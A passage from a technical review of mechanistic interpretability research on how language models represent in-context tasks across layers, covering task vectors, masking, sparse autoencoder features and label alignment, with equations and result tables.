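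Findings differ on whether attention heads in the last layers matter for translation. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports important heads for translating single words between layers 12 and 20 and in the final two layers. Lasnier and colleagues tested whole sentences in Llama 2 7B and found that the last-layer head this earlier paper had ranked first had almost no effect.

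Fine-tuning also worked best in layers below the plateau. Sia and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small correction to a weight matrix while keeping the original weights fixed. They applied it to the attention output of a single layer in GPT-Neo or BLOOM, using 800 sentence pairs and no instructions. That is far too little data to learn French, so the training mainly taught the model that it should translate. Training any layer helped somewhat, but early-to-middle layers gave the most improvement, and the best layer was often near the start of the steep part of the masking curve.

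The later version found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. With only 400 pairs, training for translation into English worked mainly at layers 10 to 15, and training for translation into French failed at every layer. Late layers are at a disadvantage in this test, as they are with injection, because few layers remain above them. That would not explain why the lowest layers are not the best.

### Tasks with more than one step

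Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, applied the same masking to 15 tasks that each combine two steps, such as finding an antonym and then capitalising it ("fast" becomes "Slow"). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with five demonstrations per prompt. As they started the mask at later layers, the models often first gave the answer to one step alone ("slow"), then gave the full answer when the mask started later still. A mask can therefore hide one part of a task and leave another intact, so a single recognition point is too simple a description of these tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues caution that they picked steps of clearly different kinds, which probably makes the separation easier to see.

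They also masked written requirements instead of demonstrations, in 69 longer instructions given to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A language model scored the responses. As the mask started at later layers, scores for following the required output format rose sharply between layers 17 and 20, while scores for tone and required content rose gradually.

### Why masking and injection can give different layers

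Injection and masking sometimes agree closely. Tikhonov and colleagues' injection curve for Llama-3-8B peaks around layer 15, and the masking curve for Llama 3.1 8B levels off at layers 13 to 16, though the tasks were different. There are also good reasons why either method could give a later layer than the other.

Masking can succeed at a lower layer than injection because it preserves what every token of the query has already received from the demonstrations. In the colour prompt, for example, heads might have copied the rule to "Corn" by layer 12 but not to the final arrow until layer 16. Masking from layer 13 would do no harm, because the arrow could still get the rule from "Corn". Injecting the arrow's layer-12 state into a run without demonstrations would fail, because neither the arrow nor "Corn" would have the rule. In a translation prompt, the information could be spread over a whole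 sentence, and each generated word can receive more from the demonstrations in the layers below the mask.

Lasnier and colleagues got whole-sentence translation from vectors, but they added them at every generated token and at several layers. When they used about 1% of the heads for output language and another 1% for meaning, Gemma 3 12B translated about as well without an instruction as it normally does with one. They did not test whether a vector at a single position would be enough.

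Injection can also succeed at a lower layer than masking. Todd and colleagues add their function vector at layer 9 of GPT-J, but the vector includes the usual output of some heads in higher layers. Masking from layer 10 would stop those heads from attending to the demonstrations, so success at layer 9 does not contradict a later recognition point. Hendel's method puts a state back in at the layer it came from, so it does not supply the output of higher heads in advance.

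Yang, Li and colleagues used both methods on the same two-step tasks, but their injection test doesn't show whether one vector can carry everything that masking preserves. They averaged the last token's state over prompts for a combined task, then wrote it into prompts for each step separately, choosing the best layer each time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for "antonym, then capitalise" recovered 92% of the benefit of demonstrations for antonyms but only 24% for capitalising. A vector that conveyed both steps perfectly would turn "fast" into "Slow", which is the wrong answer to either step alone, so the low score for capitalising doesn't show that the vector lost the second step.

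## How is the task representation built up through the early and middle layers?

Injection and masking show roughly the layer after which the end of the prompt stops depending on the demonstrations. They show much less about earlier layers, where attention heads have to assemble a rule from examples at different positions in the prompt.

In the colour prompt, the model can first combine an input with its answer at the word "Red". Attention heads cannot read from later tokens, so the hidden states of "Apple" and the arrow after it cannot reflect which answer the prompt gives. The hidden state of "Green" can draw on both pairs.

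### From the answer tokens to the last token

In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the hidden state of a demonstration's answer a local task vector. They use "global task vector" for the kind that Hendel and colleagues studied. In their prompt "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is", the local vectors are at "Beijing" and "Tokyo" and the global vector is at the final "is".

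They compared two groups of tasks. In the five knowledge tasks (antonyms, and the capitals, languages, professions and religions of places or people), the model has probably seen most of the pairs in training, so the examples only have to indicate which relation is meant. In the categorisation tasks, the examples define the rule. One task labels a string 0 if it has up to five characters and 1 if it is longer, as in "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is". Others sort digits by whether they are below 5, or pairs of numbers by whether the second is at least as large as the first. A single example such as "cat is 0" fits many rules, so the model has to combine several examples.

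To test the local vectors, Zheng and colleagues saved the states of all the answer tokens in a proper prompt and used them to overwrite the answer-token states of a dummy prompt at the same layer. The dummy prompt had different inputs and random labels, so any knowledge of the rule had to come from the inserted states. They tested the global vector with Hendel's method, using no demonstrations in the receiving prompt. Their main model was LLaMA 7B, and the prompts usually had four demonstrations for knowledge tasks and eight for categorisation.

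For capitals, local vectors worked best at layers 6 to 10 (relative depth 0.19 to 0.31) and the global vector at layers 12 to 15 (0.38 to 0.47). Zheng and colleagues conclude that information collects at the answer tokens first and converges on the last token a few layers later. As is common with layer sweeps, there is another possible explanation: a local vector inserted at layer 14 could fail because the last token has already received the information it uses from the dummy answers. But that explanation also requires the transfer to happen below layer 14, so it supports the same sequence. It also agrees with the masking results, in which LLaMA 7B no longer needed the demonstrations from about layer 14 onward when translating into English.

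The table gives LLaMA 7B's accuracy at the best layer for each method. Each vector came either from a single prompt or from an average over many.

| Task | Real demonstrations | Global, one prompt | Global, averaged | Local, one prompt | Local, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Antonyms | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Religions | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
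| String length, simple strings | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| String length, random characters | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Digits | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Number pairs, 16 demonstrations | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

On the last four tasks, the global vector often scores little better than the 0.50 expected from guessing between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues infer that categorisation tasks have no global vector, and that the model answers them using the separate local vectors.

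The results only partly support this. Local vectors recover much less than real demonstrations do on string length, and they are also close to chance on number pairs. The comparison is also uneven, because local vectors go into a prompt full of 0s and 1s, while the global vector goes into a prompt with neither. When global injection failed, the model often produced a token other than 0 or 1, which counts as wrong. Part of the local vectors' advantage could therefore come from the visible labels rather than the rule.

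Results for other models vary. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, local vectors from a single prompt matched or beat the global ones on nearly every categorisation task, usually by 7 to 10 percentage points. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, the averaged global vector scored 0.80 on number pairs, far above both the local vectors and the 0.58 that the model reached with 16 real demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works for every task and model, and that they don't know why.

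Erasing answer tokens gives better evidence than transplanting them that the two groups of tasks differ. When Zheng and colleagues set the answer tokens' states to zero in the capitals task, accuracy held up until they had erased all of them. In the string-length task, each further erasure lowered accuracy. We would expect this if any one country-capital pair is enough to indicate the relation, while each labelled string narrows down the boundary a little more. Even for capitals, though, the local vectors are not copies of a single task vector, because replacing each of them with the average over all the answer tokens in the prompt reduced accuracy to 0.00.

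Saliency scores suggest another difference between the tasks. An attention weight's saliency score is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. At layer 14, attention from the final "is" to the answer tokens had the highest scores. In the capitals task, later answers scored higher than earlier ones, as expected if "Tokyo" had already received information from "Beijing". The string-length task showed no such trend.

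In the string-length task, Zheng and colleagues also found that the answer tokens' states cluster by exact string length in early layers, most distinctly at layer 2. The lengths then gradually blend together, while the two labels stay apart at every layer. Removing the ten dimensions that best encode length greatly reduced accuracy in early layers but had almost no effect from about layer 13. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the answer tokens by then hold a more abstract summary of the example. It could also mean that the last token has stopped drawing information from them, in which case removing anything from them would make little difference.

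### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

The hidden state of an answer token contains much besides the task, such as the meaning of the answer word itself. Researchers can try to separate these ingredients with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild hidden states from a few components at a time. In its basic form, it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

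where $h$ is a hidden state, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\sigma$ a function that sets many entries of $f$ to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. Each entry of $f$ is a feature with its own direction in hidden-state space, given by a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

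Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this method to Gemma 1 2B, a pretrained open model with 18 layers. They used 23 tasks, most of them from Todd's set. Their task vectors were the average hidden states of the arrows at layer 12, where adding such a vector was especially effective.

Passing a task vector through the autoencoder gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore searched for a better set. They started from the autoencoder's weights $\theta$, rebuilt a vector from them, added it to prompts without demonstrations, and adjusted the weights to minimise

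$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and the second pushes unneeded weights to zero. In Gemma 1 2B, this removed up to about 70% of the active features without weakening the vector.

Many of the surviving features have an easily recognisable role. One is active in ordinary text on the "and" of "hot and cold", just before an antonym appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of their total activity is on the arrows, where the model must answer next. Adding one such feature to a prompt without demonstrations generally helped with only one task. Translation tasks were an exception because several of them share a feature, and the model seems to represent the particular language separately.

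The researchers searched for other features that influence the answer and found a second group, the task-detection features. About 97% of their activity is on the answers in the demonstrations, the same positions as the local vectors of Zheng and colleagues. To test these features, the researchers put a made-up pair into the prompt and added a detection feature to the hidden state of its answer. This worked best at layers 10 and 11 (a relative depth of about 0.6), just below the layer they used for execution features (about 0.67).

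The evidence for a link between the two groups comes from an ablation. For each task, Kharlapenko and colleagues paired the detection feature and the execution feature with the strongest effects. They then removed the detection feature's direction while holding all attention weights fixed, so heads attended to the same tokens but those tokens carried less information. The matching execution feature activated substantially less for most tasks. Among translation tasks, removing one task's detection feature also weakened other tasks' execution features. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

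This is some of the most direct evidence that a pretrained model first detects the task at the example answers and then passes the result to the position where it must produce its own answer. It is less informative about depth, because the search covered only layers 10 to 17. Earlier layers were left out partly because the method's estimates of each feature's effect were unreliable there, so detection could well begin below layer 10. The researchers also preferred layer 11 to layer 10 because layer 11 is next to layer 12, so the one-layer gap between detection and execution partly reflects their choice.

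The names "detection" and "execution" may also be slightly too strong. One detection feature is active on country names such as "Croatia" and "Ireland" in ordinary text. Such a feature could indicate that the answers are countries without indicating whether the inputs are cities, landmarks or people. When the researchers subtracted execution features from prompts that contained demonstrations, the damage was much less task-specific than the benefit from adding them.

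Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the model classifies the prompt as one of the tasks it already knows. A model can have a ready-made antonym feature because antonyms are common in text, but there is no reason to expect one for an arbitrary boundary between short and long strings. On such tasks, Zheng and colleagues had trouble finding a single vector for the whole rule.

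### When in the prompt the representation appears

Li and colleagues found that the hidden states remained sensitive to the task throughout the prompt. Transferable representations, the ones that still work in another run, appeared only "just-in-time", as the model needed them, rather than forming at the first demonstration and being refined with each new one.

The execution features in Gemma 1 2B show the same timing. They are active mostly on the arrows, with about 3% of their activity on the last tokens of the inputs and less than 1% on the line breaks between pairs. Between one answer and the next arrow, the model apparently doesn't keep the task in the form that produces an answer, although information about the task remains available at earlier tokens.

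Li and colleagues mostly inserted one state at one token and one layer, so they would have missed a representation spread over several tokens or layers, as in the car-description task of Tikhonov and colleagues. Li and colleagues also caution that the pattern may not carry over to ordinary language, where the boundaries between tasks are often unclear.

### How clearly tasks separate at each layer

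The experiments of Zheng, Kharlapenko and Li all intervene in a run of the model. Other studies measure the hidden states as they are and ask how clearly states from different tasks separate at each depth. This gives a smoother picture across layers, but a representation that an observer can read isn't necessarily one that the model uses. (These measurements compare one task with another. The separation of answers within a task, such as "positive" from "negative", is a different quantity.)

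*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) finds that task vectors work better in pretrained models when the task decodability score, which summarizes how distinctly hidden states cluster by task, is high. With ten demonstrations, hidden states for the logical operations AND and OR form distinct clusters, as do those for picking out nouns and pronouns. States for XOR and XNOR, and for adjectives and prepositions, still overlap with a class labelled "Null". The clusters become more distinct with more demonstrations.

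This correlation across tasks is a reason to take readability seriously, but it cannot show that separation makes a vector effective. If a model never properly learned XOR, for example, that could explain both why its states don't cluster and why its task vector doesn't work.

*From Compression to Expression* (2025) tracks the separation between tasks from layer to layer. It uses five letter tasks (copying a letter, giving the next letter, the previous letter, the letter two places later, or the upper-case form), with 100 prompts per task and 15 demonstrations per prompt. The query is the same in every prompt, so any differences between the final states must come from the demonstrations.

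The relevant quantity is the spread of states within a task compared with the distance between tasks. Let $\mu_t^l$ be the average state for task $t$ after layer $l$, and $s_t^l$ the average squared distance of that task's states from it. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$, the ratio is

$$\frac{s_t^l + s_{t'}^l}{2\,\lVert \mu_t^l - \mu_{t'}^l \rVert^2}$$

and averaging over all pairs of tasks gives one number per layer. A low value means that prompts for the same task lead to nearly the same state whichever demonstrations they contain, while different tasks lead to clearly different states.

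*From Compression to Expression* reports a pattern it calls layerwise compression-expansion, in which states of the same task first draw together relative to the distance between tasks, then spread out again in later layers. The ratio of within-task spread to between-task distance can rise either because the states within a task move apart or because the averages of different tasks move closer together. Neither requires the task information to disappear. For example, "next letter" and "upper case" both end in a single letter, so their states could become more alike once the model is preparing to output one.

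The pattern appears in the pretrained transformers Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder. It also appears in Mamba, which has no standard attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state. The compression of task information therefore does not seem to depend on how transformers move it between tokens.

### The peak at mid-depth

A more specific measurement lies behind the finding of Yan and colleagues that hidden states in pretrained models fit the task vectors best in the middle layers. Their twelve models read 20 demonstrations of one of Todd's word tasks, in the format "input: output". For each of twelve tasks, the task vector was the average state at the colon after the query, over 100 prompts. Yan and colleagues then took new prompts and calculated

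$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is a new state, $\hat{h}$ is the closest point to it in the space that the task vectors span, and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all prompts. A value of 1 means that the state lies entirely in that space. A value near 0 means that knowing the task vectors is no better than knowing the overall average, and the value can be slightly negative.

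In all twelve models, the curve rises through the early layers, peaks between 41% and 71% of the way through the layers, and declines towards the output. The table shows seven of the models. It also gives the fit at the same layer for unusual tasks, such as doubling a word ("run" to "runrun") or spelling the answer backwards, and for ordinary prose with no task.

| Model | Peak layer | Relative depth | Fit, word tasks | Fit, unusual tasks | Fit, ordinary prose |
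|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 15 of 36 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 of 34 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 of 28 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

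In Llama 3.1 8B, the peak is at the layer from which the model can translate into English without attending to the demonstrations. In Qwen2.5 7B, the peak is in the last third of the network, so Yan and colleagues' term "mid-depth" covers a wide range.

Gemma 3 4B has the best fit of the seven models, but most of that fit is unrelated to tasks. Its states share a large common direction whatever the input, so even ordinary prose fits fairly well. Without the prose control, Gemma would have looked like the clearest case.

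The poor fit for unusual tasks is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models handle unfamiliar tasks in a separate, nearly perpendicular part of hidden-state space. Qwen2.5 7B did the double words task correctly 73% of the time, so it must represent that task somehow. But the measurement covers only the directions that the twelve word tasks use, so a thirteenth familiar task might also lie partly outside them.

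A state's position among the task vectors also indicates which task the prompt demonstrated. Yan and colleagues expressed each state as a weighted mixture of five task vectors and checked whether the correct task's vector had the largest weight. After one demonstration, it did no more often than chance in any model. After four, it did at least 97% of the time, and after 20 it always did.

It was always right even in Llama 3 8B, which had a median accuracy of only 0.08 across the tasks in the same experiments. Zheng and colleagues measured much higher accuracy in Llama 3 8B, 0.90 for antonyms and 0.92 for capitals. Yan and colleagues counted only whether the first token of the answer was right, which may explain much of the gap. If the low accuracy is real, the task can be read perfectly from a model that hardly ever performs it.

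### Why the fit might peak there

Yan and colleagues offer a tentative three-stage explanation. In the early layers, the model computes general statistics of the prompt that are useful for both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. By the middle layers, it has the information it needs to identify the task, and the hidden state lies close to the task vectors. In the last layers, it rewrites the hidden state to predict the next token, so the task no longer appears as a separate direction.

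Most of the support comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Interventions in these models show that the middle layers use the task vectors. In six-layer models trained on Markov chains, one intervention took the part of the hidden state that lies in the space of the task vectors and subtracted it 2.5 times over at layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0), which is harsher than simply removing it. This eliminated all of the benefit that the models normally get from context on the main training tasks, and about 13% of the benefit on tasks absent from training.

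They also found directions outside that space that matter for new tasks. Suppressing those directions at layers 2 to 4 severely damaged predictions on new tasks but barely affected the main ones. At the last layer, it heavily damaged predictions on the main tasks too. This loss of selectivity is expected if the state by then mostly encodes the coming prediction, however the model arrived at it. In the first two layers, the directions that matter for new tasks overlap with the space of the task vectors far more than random directions would, which fits the idea that tasks share early computation.

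These results don't prove that pretrained models go through the same stages, because Yan and colleagues did not intervene in pretrained models. Their measurements on two instruction-tuned models suggest that the depth of the task representation depends on how hard the task is to infer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a list of first-person statements typical of one of three personas, such as "agreeableness" or "psychopathy", followed by the line "Another statement about myself:". The persona serves as the task here.

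With no statements, the three persona vectors had equal weights of 0.33 by construction. With psychopathic statements, the weight on the psychopathy vector rose to 0.50 after four statements, 0.73 after 64 and 0.95 after 128. In mixed lists, that weight rose almost in proportion to the share of psychopathic statements, which suggests that the hidden state contains a graded estimate and not just a choice of the most likely persona.

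These figures are from layer 6 of 32, well below the peak for word tasks in the same family of models. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the clearest layer was the very first. The comparison is not exact, because Yan and colleagues selected these layers by how far the correct weight stood above the others, not by $R^2$, and the weights were still high at layer 12 in both models. Their explanation is that the order of the statements doesn't matter, so the model only has to pool them, which a single layer of attention could do. Finding the relation between "hot" and "cold" requires the model to combine an input with its answer before it can compare examples. (In the small models too, sequences with longer dependencies moved the best layer one step deeper.)

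Another version of the persona experiment gives a hint of the last stage. The prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" with answers in character, followed by a new question. At layer 12, the hidden states for all twelve test questions about psychopathy moved towards the same point as the number of examples grew. At layer 32, the states for questions the persona would answer "No" had split off from the rest in the direction of that answer.

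## What changes when hidden states align with the answer words?

In the persona experiment of Yan and colleagues, the hidden states at layer 32 had split according to whether the answer would be "No". Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, studied how such splits between the answers to a single task develop from layer to layer. (Most of the same group wrote *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, which is a separate paper.)

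Their framework covers only classification tasks with single-token answers, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". They argue that accuracy on such tasks depends on two properties of the hidden states, separability and label alignment. Separability is how well a flat boundary can divide the states of queries with different correct answers. Label alignment is high if the states divide along the directions of the answer words' unembedding vectors.

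### Why accuracy cannot exceed separability

Take $n$ queries with two possible answers, A and B, and let $h_i$ be the hidden state at the last token of query $i$. For a vector $u$ of length 1, the separability along $u$ is the fraction of queries that fall on the correct side of zero:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\#\{i \in A : u \cdot h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : u \cdot h_i < 0\}\Big)$$

The maximum separability $S^*$ is the largest value of $S(u)$ over all directions. Yang and colleagues prove that

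$$\mathrm{Acc} \le S^*$$

The model prefers A's word to B's when $w_A \cdot h_i > w_B \cdot h_i$, which is the same as $(w_A - w_B) \cdot h_i > 0$. If the vocabulary contained only these two words, accuracy would equal the separability along $w_A - w_B$, which can't be higher than the separability along the best direction. The rest of the vocabulary can only lower accuracy, since the model is wrong whenever it ranks any other word first.

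Accuracy reaches $S^*$ if two conditions hold. No other word may outscore both answer words on any query, which Yang and colleagues call output alignment. And $w_A - w_B$ must point in the direction that separates the classes best, which they call directional alignment and which corresponds to label alignment. (With more than two possible answers, the bound becomes a weighted average of $S^*$ over all pairs of answers.)

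### A two-dimensional example

Suppose hidden states have only two entries. Half the queries belong to class A and have the state (2, 1), and the other half belong to class B and have the state (−2, 1). The unembedding vectors are (0, 1) for A's word and (0, −1) for B's.

The sign of the first entry separates the classes perfectly, so $S^* = 1$. But both unembedding vectors have a zero in that position, so the first entry has no effect on the scores. In both classes, A's word scores 1 and B's word scores −1, so the model always answers A and its accuracy is 50%.

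If a layer then adds twice the first entry to the second, the states become (2, 5) and (−2, −3). For class A, A's word now scores 5 and B's word −5. For class B, B's word scores 3 and A's word −3. Accuracy rises to 100%, although separability was already perfect. The layer has only copied a distinction already present in the states into the direction that determines the output.

Output alignment can fail when a third word outscores the correct answer. For example, a word with the unembedding vector (3, 0) scores 6 on the state (2, 5), while A's word scores 5, so accuracy falls back to 50%. The states still separate perfectly along the direction of the two answer words. In a real model, the correct word has to outscore tens of thousands of others.

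Real models given demonstrations in the prompt have a milder form of the first problem, even in their last layer. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) compares the usual method, picking the answer word with the highest score, with one that doesn't use unembedding vectors. The second method averages the final hidden states for each class over 16 labelled examples, then assigns a new query to the class with the nearest average. Over ten datasets and six models (OPT 2.7B, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Llama 2), it improved performance by roughly 20% over the best competing method, which had the same number of labelled examples. The final states therefore contained distinctions between classes that the models did not fully use in their answers.

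### Measuring the two properties

Yang and colleagues can't check every possible direction, so they estimate separability by training a logistic classifier on half of the hidden states and measuring its accuracy on the other half. Testing on unseen queries also matters because, with far fewer points than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. They used at most 1,000 queries per dataset, while a hidden state in Llama 2 70B has 8,192 entries.

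The accuracy of the logit lens at each layer measures output alignment. Label alignment has several measures, including the share of the hidden states' variance that lies along $w_A - w_B$, and the gap between the class averages in that direction relative to the spread within each class. In the two-dimensional example, the share of variance along $w_A - w_B$ rises from 0 to 80% when the layer makes its addition.

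They also compute an effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the states vary substantially:

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the states after subtracting their average, so each $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance in one direction. $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 10 if it is spread equally over ten directions.

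### Separability rises first, then alignment

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma with 2 and 7 billion. They ran the models above 10 billion parameters with weights rounded to 4 bits. Of the six main datasets, SST-2 has film-review sentences to label "positive" or "negative", SUBJ has sentences to label "subjective" or "objective", and TREC has questions to sort by the type of answer they need. The task in the other three, SNLI, RTE and CB, is to judge whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt had eight randomly chosen demonstrations.

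In Llama 2 70B, averaged over the datasets, separability rises quickly in the early layers while label alignment stays low. Separability then levels off, and all the measures of label alignment rise sharply together. The effective dimension rises, then begins to fall when alignment improves, which means the states are concentrating along fewer directions. These changes occur in a similar order in the other six models.

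Without demonstrations, label alignment rises much less and the effective dimension keeps growing. But separability is only slightly lower, even though Llama 2 70B's accuracy drops from 80.57% to 0.24%.

If the hidden states of positive and negative reviews separate nearly as well without demonstrations, their separation in the early layers is not a sign that the model has inferred the task. Llama 2 70B apparently encodes a review's sentiment even without demonstrations. The demonstrations have to indicate that the answer should be about sentiment rather than, say, the film's genre, and which words to use. A classifier trained to detect sentiment doesn't show whether the model has inferred either of these. The rise in separability in the early layers therefore adds little to the evidence that models represent the inferred task there.

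Yang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations improve accuracy mainly through alignment. In their framework this must be largely true, because separability hardly changes, but the 80-point gap combines two kinds of alignment. A model that picked between "positive" and "negative" at random would be right about half the time. At 0.24% accuracy, the model presumably rarely gives any of the permitted words. Much of the gap must therefore come from other words outscoring all the answer words, as the third word does in the example.

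An experiment by Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, helps to tell these two kinds of alignment apart. They took hidden states from Llama 3 8B with and without demonstrations, and averaged the difference over many queries. They then added a multiple of this average to the state of each query without demonstrations, and scored the words directly with the unembedding matrix:

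$$r_v = w_v \cdot h_{\mathrm{zero}} + \lambda\, w_v \cdot \bar{c}$$

where $h_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the state without demonstrations, $\bar{c}$ is the average difference and $\lambda$ sets its strength. On SST-2 this reached about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for ordinary in-context learning.

The second term is the same for every query, so it can raise "positive" and "negative" above other words, or correct a bias towards one of them, but it can't make positive reviews differ from negative ones along $w_A - w_B$ if they don't differ already. Adding a constant would not have helped in the two-dimensional example. Choraria and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and values of $\lambda$, and their best accuracy was 86%. This means that the states without demonstrations already differed considerably along that direction, at least in the layers that worked best. The same method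 recovered much less of the accuracy on TREC and on AG News, which has four news topics as labels. Demonstrations may therefore help with simple sentiment mostly by favouring the right pair of words, while tasks with more classes seem to need more than a constant shift.

The sequence of phases in Yang and colleagues' results does not depend much on the prompt. It appears with 4 to 24 demonstrations and when demonstrations are chosen for their similarity to the query. It also appears, in a weaker form, when the labels are arbitrary symbols. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations steadily improves label alignment but barely changes separability.

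### How deep is the change?

Yang and colleagues place the alignment phase in the "middle-to-late layers", but it can begin earlier. To see when answer words appear, they took the directions in which the hidden states vary most and applied the unembedding matrix to them. On SST-2, the words decoded from layer 20 of Llama 2 70B are unrelated to sentiment. At layer 21, "negative" is second on the list. Layer 21 of 80 is at a relative depth of 0.26, in the first third of the network and before layer 26, where Todd and colleagues inject their function vectors into the same model.

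The depth also depends on the dataset. On TREC and the three datasets about whether statements follow from each other, answer words or closely related words such as "correct" appear between layers 19 and 25. On SUBJ, "objective" first appears at layer 52 (0.65). In the same model, alignment can begin about 30 layers later on one task than on another, which the curves averaged over datasets don't show.

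Choraria and colleagues repeated the separability and alignment measurements on Llama 3 8B with SST-2, AG News and TREC. They also found that separability rises first and peaks in the early-to-middle layers, but alignment sharpened only in the final layers. The difference may come from their measure of alignment, the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the correct answer's unembedding vector, which can be small even when the classes separate well. Suppose the states (2, 5) and (−2, −3) had a third entry of 50, and the answer words' unembedding vectors had a 0 there. The model's answers would not change, but the cosine similarity for class A would drop from 0.93 to 0.10.

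The logit lens is unreliable at intermediate layers, so the layer where a word first appears only roughly indicates when the model starts to favour it. On SST-2, however, the change from layer 20 to layer 21 is abrupt.

### What later layers keep and remove

After hidden states begin to align with the answer words, the model still has to score those words above all others. Yang and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in consecutive layers to see which ones the next layer preserves. In most layers, the preserved directions correspond to words related to the labels, while the lost ones correspond to unrelated words. On SUBJ, for example, the directions that layer 59 preserves correspond to words such as "objective", "facts" and "plot".

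Yang and colleagues tested whether unrelated directions lower accuracy by removing them. They collected the states of all the queries at a given layer, kept only the ten directions with the most variation, and applied the unembedding matrix to the result. In Llama 2 70B this raised the accuracy of the logit lens by more than 10%, with the largest gains soon after alignment begins. The procedure adds no information about the answers, so the states must already have contained the right answer, along with variation that made other words score higher. However, finding the ten directions requires the states of many queries, and the model has only one to work with. The experiment therefore shows that removing unrelated variation would help, but not that later layers remove it in this way.

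The gains were larger for text classification than for judging whether one statement follows from another. The number of directions needed depends on the number of labels. A single direction is sometimes enough for two labels, but on TREC, which has six, keeping only one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, trained a filter that a model can apply to one query at a time. The filter multiplies the last token's hidden state by $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which compresses it to a few numbers, and then by $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which expands it again. They trained only the filter, using prompts without demonstrations. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries, a filter that kept at most two dimensions greatly raised accuracy on SST-2, which had been near zero.

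Cho and colleagues then changed the required answers from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B". Retraining both matrices gave an accuracy of 0.88, retraining only $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ gave 0.84, and retraining only $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gave 0.00. The filter can therefore keep the $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ that extracts sentiment and use a new $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to connect it to new words. This supports treating alignment as a separate step from identifying a review's sentiment. However, the filter was trained on labelled examples, and the model itself may not separate the two steps in the same way.

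Alignment stops improving before the output. In the last few layers of Llama 2 70B, the hidden states lose some directions related to the labels, and unrelated words return. On CB, for example, the directions that layer 80 removes include "false" and "Yes". Logit-lens accuracy falls slightly in these layers. Yang and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that late layers tend to encode common, uninformative words.

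When the demonstrations have incorrect labels, later layers can align hidden states with the wrong answer words. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied the logit lens to prompts with correct and incorrect labels. The model's predictions were similar for both in early layers but diverged sharply at a certain layer, after which accuracy with incorrect labels progressively declined. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the decline to attention heads in late layers that copy the false labels.

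### Removing previous-token and induction heads

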